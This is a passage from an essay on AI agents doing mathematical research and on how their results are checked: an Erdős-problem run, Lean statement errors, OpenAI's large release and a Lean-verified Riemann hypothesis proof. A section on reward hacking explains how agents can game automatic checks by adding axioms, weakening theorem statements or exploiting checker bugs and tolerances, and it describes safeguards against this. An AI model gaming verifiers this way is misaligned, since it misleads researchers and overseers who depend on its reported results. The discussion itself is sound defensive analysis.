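Their decision also had a drawback. The agents apparently did not find the better upper bound that the researchers had asked for, since Wesley's list of new results does not include one. A better bound was possible, because AgentDiscover has reached 0.38077. A mathematician interested in the problem would probably be delighted with the lower bound, but a user who needed the step function would have paid for a week or two of work and received something else.

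### Book Ramsey numbers

The families for Book Ramsey numbers are harder to grade. To prove that such a number is larger than N, one colours the connections between N points in two colours without creating a single-coloured copy of the book. For example, if five points form a ring, with connections between neighbours coloured red and the rest blue, no triangle has a single colour. The number for a book of one triangle is therefore at least 6.

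The ring belongs to a classical infinite family of colourings, one for each prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. The points are numbered from 0 to p − 1, and the edge between two points is red if their difference is a square modulo p and blue otherwise. The colouring contains no single-coloured book of (p − 1)/4 triangles, so the Ramsey number for that book is at least p + 1. A rule that settles infinitely many cases is far more useful than a table of colourings that a computer found one at a time.

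Wesley's agents discovered new infinite families for these numbers. The families were requested if the task statement asked for one, as the statement for Kakeya sets did. If it asked only for good colourings of particular sizes, they were a by-product that went well beyond the assignment. In both cases, the agents were working on their assigned subject.

| Result | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kakeya family for p ≡ 3 (mod 4) | Requested | An infinite family was the stated goal |
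| 604 spheres in eleven dimensions | Requested | The task was to fit more spheres |
| Proof that the D₁₁ lattice stops at 582 | By-product | It ruled out one place to search |
| Three different arrangements of 604 spheres | By-product | One was enough for the record |
| Records for the Kakeya needle and sign uncertainty problems | Requested | They improve the assigned measure |
| Lower bound for minimum overlap | Unrequested | It can't improve an upper bound |
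| Book Ramsey families | Requested or by-product | The wording of the task decides |

### Where numerical search does better

The Station's emphasis on theory doesn't suit every problem. According to 网易, the paper acknowledges that AlphaEvolve's search did better on problems that require extremely irregular numerical optimisation. Some of the best objects found so far have no neat description. An agent that looks for symmetry there may waste its time, while a loop that tries thousands of small changes keeps improving its answer.

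Computing limits may partly explain this. AlphaEvolve can spend hours evaluating one program, whereas the Station's experiments usually had to finish within half an hour, which favours proofs over long searches. With more time per experiment, the agents might have matched more of AlphaEvolve's numerical records but also had less reason to prove anything. If 网易 is right about what pushed them towards theory, the Station's best by-product resulted partly from a time limit that its designers imposed.

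### A fixed pipeline told to generalise

Nobody has given a fixed pipeline and a group of free agents the same instruction to find general rules and prove them, then compared the results. Several results suggest that the pipeline would do reasonably well. Deep Think's generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 and ProofCouncil's stronger intermediate result in First Proof both came from systems that could not choose the problem.

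A scaffold can also contain instructions for changing the question. The workflow in *Thinking Like a Mathematician* revises its own intermediate questions and keeps records that connect each final theorem to the results of those revisions. On a free-boundary problem that Grad posed in 1970, it proved that in every suitable vessel close to a symmetrical ring, the possible volumes of a field-free region of plasma form a set of positive measure. On a question that Yukich posed in 1989, it found the exact constant for the square and proved a strong form of convergence. The designers instructed the system to question its goals but left it to choose the changes. By the grades used for the Station, the intermediate results are by-products, since they all served a problem that people had chosen.

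A pipeline can therefore probably match the Kakeya result if its designers add a prover and ask for a general theorem. They could also tell it to attempt the opposite bound on every optimisation problem, which would have covered minimum overlap, but they would have to think of that in advance. The next useful surprise might be a connection to another field or a mistake in the question, and no list of instructions will cover every possibility. This is the most persuasive argument for free agents in the comparison, although a single lower bound is weak evidence for it.

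The Station's prompts also make it harder to tell what agents do unasked. In their later work on machine learning, Du and Chung found that 71.7% of the compulsory reviews preceded experiments that deepened or validated an agent's existing direction. They don't report how often agents would have done the same without a review. Something similar may be true in mathematics, where agents that are regularly reminded to think broadly are following a vague standing instruction.

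It would also help to know how many of the agents' unrequested results were not worth reporting. The agents must have pursued many side questions across 14 copies of the Station, each running for a week or more. If most of these produced nothing useful, as the low ratings for the agents' extra proposals in machine learning would suggest, the lower bound was a lucky find that took a lot of computation, and someone had to recognise it among the rest. The August dialogues are public, so a mathematician could count the side questions in a sample of them and see how often one led to a useful result.

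## Whether the results can be checked

Somebody still has to check what agents find. A common objection to giving them more freedom is that AI systems already produce results faster than mathematicians can read them, and that agents choosing their own questions will add results nobody was waiting for.

In the second round of First Proof, about 30 referees spent two days checking 39 solutions, or roughly a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, checking the 722 papers OpenAI released on October 6 would take about 1,100 working days, or five years for one person. The profession as a whole could manage that, but the figure is probably an underestimate, since some of the papers are very long and only a few specialists can judge them.

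### Four questions about a result

How much of this work a computer can take over depends on what one wants to know.

| Question | Evaluator | Lean | Human referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the result valid? | Yes, for an explicit object it can test exactly | Yes, for the theorem as written in Lean | Usually, but slowly and with some mistakes |
| Does the formal statement match the problem? | No | No | Yes, if the definitions are short enough to read |
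| Is it new? | Only whether a score beats the known record | No | Often, after a search of the literature |
| Does anyone understand it? | No | No | Referees can at least say whether they do |

Evaluators are most reliable for constructions. Anyone can verify that 604 spheres fit by recomputing the distances between them, without knowing how an agent found the arrangement. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) relies entirely on tests of this kind. Its problems require hard mathematical discovery, but ordinary programs can check the answers without formal proofs. Lean extends this certainty to proofs. Neither method checks whether the same result has already been published.

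### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give an unusually candid account of checking a large batch of AI proofs. In one week of December 2025, they ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open in Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them working outside their own specialities, narrowed these to 27 that deserved close attention, which specialists then examined.

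| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct only under an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Aletheia located a published solution | 5 |
| Aletheia found a solution, but people later found an earlier one | 3 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 3 |
| New solution to the whole problem | 2 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

About two thirds of the answers the verifier passed were wrong. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a problem Erdős had not meant to pose. Most of these misreadings occurred because Aletheia did not have the database's definitions and chose a legitimate but unintended meaning for a technical term. A better prompt would prevent many such cases.

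Checking the proof and the transcription would not have revealed the mistake in problem 75. The problem asks for an infinite graph that needs ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity), but in which every large finite part contains many points with no connections between them. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as worded in the database, which matched one of Erdős's papers. But Erdős had misstated the problem there, and outside experts noticed the error. Feng and colleagues supply the missing condition for a stronger version of the question: the graph must also have only ℵ₁ points.

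Finding out whether the answers were new took the most work. The team at one time counted nine new solutions, then five after further searches, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports four. Problem 1089 was answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised they had settled an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without citing it.

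They add that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also cautions against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include existing solutions that Aletheia only located, and nobody has established that all 700 problems were really open. Models have improved a lot since then, so a similar run today would probably produce fewer wrong proofs. But better proofs would help little with the 50 misread problems, whose proofs were already correct.

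### When Lean proves the wrong theorem

Requiring Lean proofs would have stopped the 137 wrong answers, but it can make a misreading harder to notice because a computer-checked proof looks final.

Suppose an agent has to prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. It writes this statement:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
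  p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p > N ∧ q > N ∧ p ≠ q ∧ q - p ≤ 2
```

In words, however large N is, there are two different primes p and q above N for which q − p is at most 2. This looks like the twin prime conjecture but is much easier to prove, because ℕ has no negative numbers, and when Lean subtracts a larger number from a smaller one there, the answer is 0. With p = 101 and q = 53, for example, q − p is 0. Any two different primes above N will therefore do, as long as p is the larger, and Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. The theorem is true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Replacing the last condition with q = p + 2 would turn it into the twin prime conjecture.

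A mistake can also make a statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zeros. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so an agent could submit a valid disproof and appear to have refuted the real theorem.

Some errors need specialist knowledge to spot. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture because it follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. The conjecture says that a certain count can't lie strictly between two infinite sizes, and the continuum hypothesis says that there are no sizes between those two.

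Longer formal statements make the comparison even harder. OpenAI's proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 has a nine-line statement in Lean, which uses mathlib's definition of the function, as Leech and colleagues point out. A number theorist who knows Lean can read that in a few minutes. By contrast, the company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. According to the Xena post, its author had yet to meet anyone who had carefully checked the most unusual groups among them. The post says the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. Presumably a list with a mistake would have been much harder to prove complete.

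Formalisation systems in 2026 mostly keep the statement separate from the proof. A short challenge file contains only the theorem, and a tool called Comparator checks that the finished proof establishes exactly that theorem. This stops an agent from weakening the statement to make its work easier, which MMAT and AlphaProof Nexus also guard against. Labelling the main theorems also makes the results easier to check. OpenAI's August release of ten results listed twelve main theorems, with the name, file and axioms for each. A reader therefore has twelve statements to compare with the papers, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains.

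Comparator only compares Lean statements with each other, so it can't check whether a Lean statement matches the original wording. Another AI model can check that, and *OpenFrontiers* used AI agents both to write and to review its statements. But the reviewing model may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the statement, so for an important theorem it still makes sense for a person to read the definitions.

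### Reward hacking and hidden evaluators

Any automatic check is a substitute for what its designers want, and a powerful search tends to find the places where the two differ. A faulty statement is one such place, and the tolerance for overlapping circles in a construction problem is another. In Lean, an agent might add a convenient axiom, change the theorem or exploit a bug in the checker. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 case study of cheating and whistleblowing by agents in autonomous research swarms.

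The usual safeguard is a hidden evaluator. The agent receives a score and perhaps some feedback but can't read the scoring code, and permissions like EurekAgent's keep it from changing that code. These restrictions make it harder for an agent to plan an exploit, but they are less effective against accidental exploits, because a search that submits thousands of candidates can find a loophole by chance and then exploit it further as the scores rise. Researchers should therefore rescore the final answer with a separate, stricter program, preferably in exact arithmetic.

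Free agents are not clearly worse than fixed loops in this respect. An agent with a command line has more ways to tamper with its surroundings, but it can also notice and correct an exploit, as Claude Code did with its circles.

### The checking of OpenAI's release

OpenAI's October release required far more checking than Aletheia's 212 answers. When it came out, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, according to Leech and colleagues, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

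OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of their release because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Together these are a small share of the release, but a count made after four days reflects how much people had read more than how many errors there are.

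The three withdrawals also show a risk of releasing many connected papers at once. The proof about polynomial equations and fractions, for example, relies on two new results, and an error in either could invalidate it.

By November 12, it was clearer how much the Lean code covered. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems come with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. This is not deception, because OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "formalised in Lean" could easily assume that it does. For many of the other theorems, nobody had yet systematically run the tests recommended in the post, though the post's author had no reason to think that any would fail.

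Checking whether the results are new should be easier than it was for Aletheia's. If somebody had already published a proof of a conjecture as famous as Lech's, specialists would very probably know. An earlier solution to one of the obscure problems in the release could more easily go unnoticed, as happened to Feng and colleagues with problem 1089.

The papers take a long time to understand. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passes on another reader's impression that most, maybe all, of them were hard to read even for experts. OpenAI disclosed the prompts for only ten results, so mathematicians can't see how much guidance the model had on the others. This limits what anyone can conclude about the model's autonomy, though it doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid.

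### What the advisory group recommends

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published its recommendations a week before the release. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use.

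For companies that continue anyway, the group says the usual customs of a preprint, peer review and talks apply if a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it. If nobody understands the result yet, the group says the company has extra duties. The table compares the main duties with what OpenAI did in October.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and credit earlier sources of the ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
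| Rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper | Also promised improvements to exposition |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking into alternatives |
| For each result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average amount of computing |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what remains | Provided Lean code for about 45% of the papers and promised more |
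| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave overall totals: about 4,000 problems posed, 372 with results |
| Support human understanding, with independent institutions deciding how to spend the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

These recommendations cover all four questions. Formal proofs address validity, the challenge files the group wants for Comparator protect the formal statement, the literature search addresses novelty, and the funding supports understanding. The list of failures is especially useful in the dispute over scaffolds, because a success rate means little without a record of what else the model tried.

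OpenAI states that it consulted the group and drew on its recommendations. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses the company of ignoring the group's central premise that such tests should not happen. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI followed some of the group's advice on how to release results but not its advice against producing them.

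### A certain proof that nobody can explain yet

The Riemann hypothesis shows that a result can be certain but poorly understood. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and Lean code, with no paper. The code has 17 million lines. That is nearly seven times the length of mathlib, the library it builds on, which has 2.5 million lines according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

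Volunteers took about a day to verify it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they established:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a file containing only mathlib's statement and found that they were the same.
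4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The variety of checkers matters because Lean had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept one. They also worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

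The Riemann hypothesis is now about as certain as any theorem in mathematics. But a person who read one line of the proof per second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to finish, and would probably understand little more at the end. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on November 25 that there was still no complete human explanation. Some of the length may be unnecessary. Hales mentions a formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. The same proportional reduction here would still leave almost seven million lines.

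For some mathematicians, this means the main work has yet to begin. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only its residue. That undervalues certainty a little. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone can follow the proof. But mathematicians can't use the proof's ideas on other problems until somebody finds them in the code and explains them.

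The verification was also fast partly because the statement was already in mathlib. According to Xena, stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean requires more than 10,000 lines of additional definitions. The checkers might accept a proof of it within a day, but people could take much longer to agree on whether those definitions state the conjecture correctly.

Even the mechanical part of checking can take a lot of computing power. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. Compilation succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent for the purpose. Anyone may repeat such a check, but that is less reassuring if few people have the equipment to do it.

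### Explanations and transcripts from the agents

Supporters of free agents can reply that the agents can write the explanations themselves. The Station's agents did so when they proved why a lattice arrangement stops at 582 spheres. Models can also improve work that is hard to read. According to theHigherGeometer's post, one reader asked Claude for a better version of OpenAI's paper on the unique games conjecture, an important problem in theoretical computer science, and got one. The advisory group agrees that models can easily and substantially improve a first draft, but doubts that they can meet the standards of attribution and exposition mathematicians expect of one another.

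A readable explanation still needs checking, as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's convincing but flawed proof in First Proof showed. The risk of being misled is smaller if the explanation accompanies a Lean proof, because a reader can compare its main steps with lemmas that the computer has verified. Feng and colleagues want people to write all mathematics papers, even those presenting fully correct AI proofs, because only a person can take responsibility for errors and missing credit.

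Full transcripts are most useful for finding out where a result came from. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs to see whether its three rediscoveries had come directly from published solutions, and apparently they had not. But a log can't show what a model learned during training. The Station's public dialogues can be used the same way, if someone has time to read many hundreds of turns of conversation among several agents. OpenAI's ten summaries are much shorter, but readers have to trust that they leave out nothing important.

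### Autonomy or volume

Most of these difficulties come from volume, and taking away an agent's freedom to choose its own direction would not have solved any of them. Aletheia works in a fixed cycle and was assigned its problems, yet it left people with 212 answers to judge. OpenAI's model also worked on assigned problems. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres came from a fixed pipeline and is harder to interpret than the Station's arrangement of 604. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician worked on with Claude, is a single result but a long one.

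Autonomy from people does add to referees' work, because a system that needs a mathematician at every step can't produce hundreds of papers at once. But checking has become faster. Hales recalls that the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work, whereas Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify their own papers. The number of valid proofs may therefore stop being a problem for referees, at least in fields that mathlib covers well.

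Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large formalisation effort but fear that a hasty one would do lasting damage. The unread definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups suggest why. If other projects build on an AI-generated definition that is slightly wrong, every theorem that depends on it may be correctly proved but not mean what readers think.

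An agent that chooses its own theorem writes both the statement and the proof, so there may be no independent statement to compare it with. Fixed pipelines mostly avoid this difficulty because an assigned problem exists before the answer, as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis did in mathlib. When the agent chooses the theorem, a reader has to work out what it says and whether it is worth having, often without the motivation of a mathematician who has waited years for the answer. The Station's lower bound for minimum overlap did not have this problem because it concerned a constant that people already cared about. A theorem about a new object that the agents had defined would be much harder to assess, even with a flawless proof in Lean.
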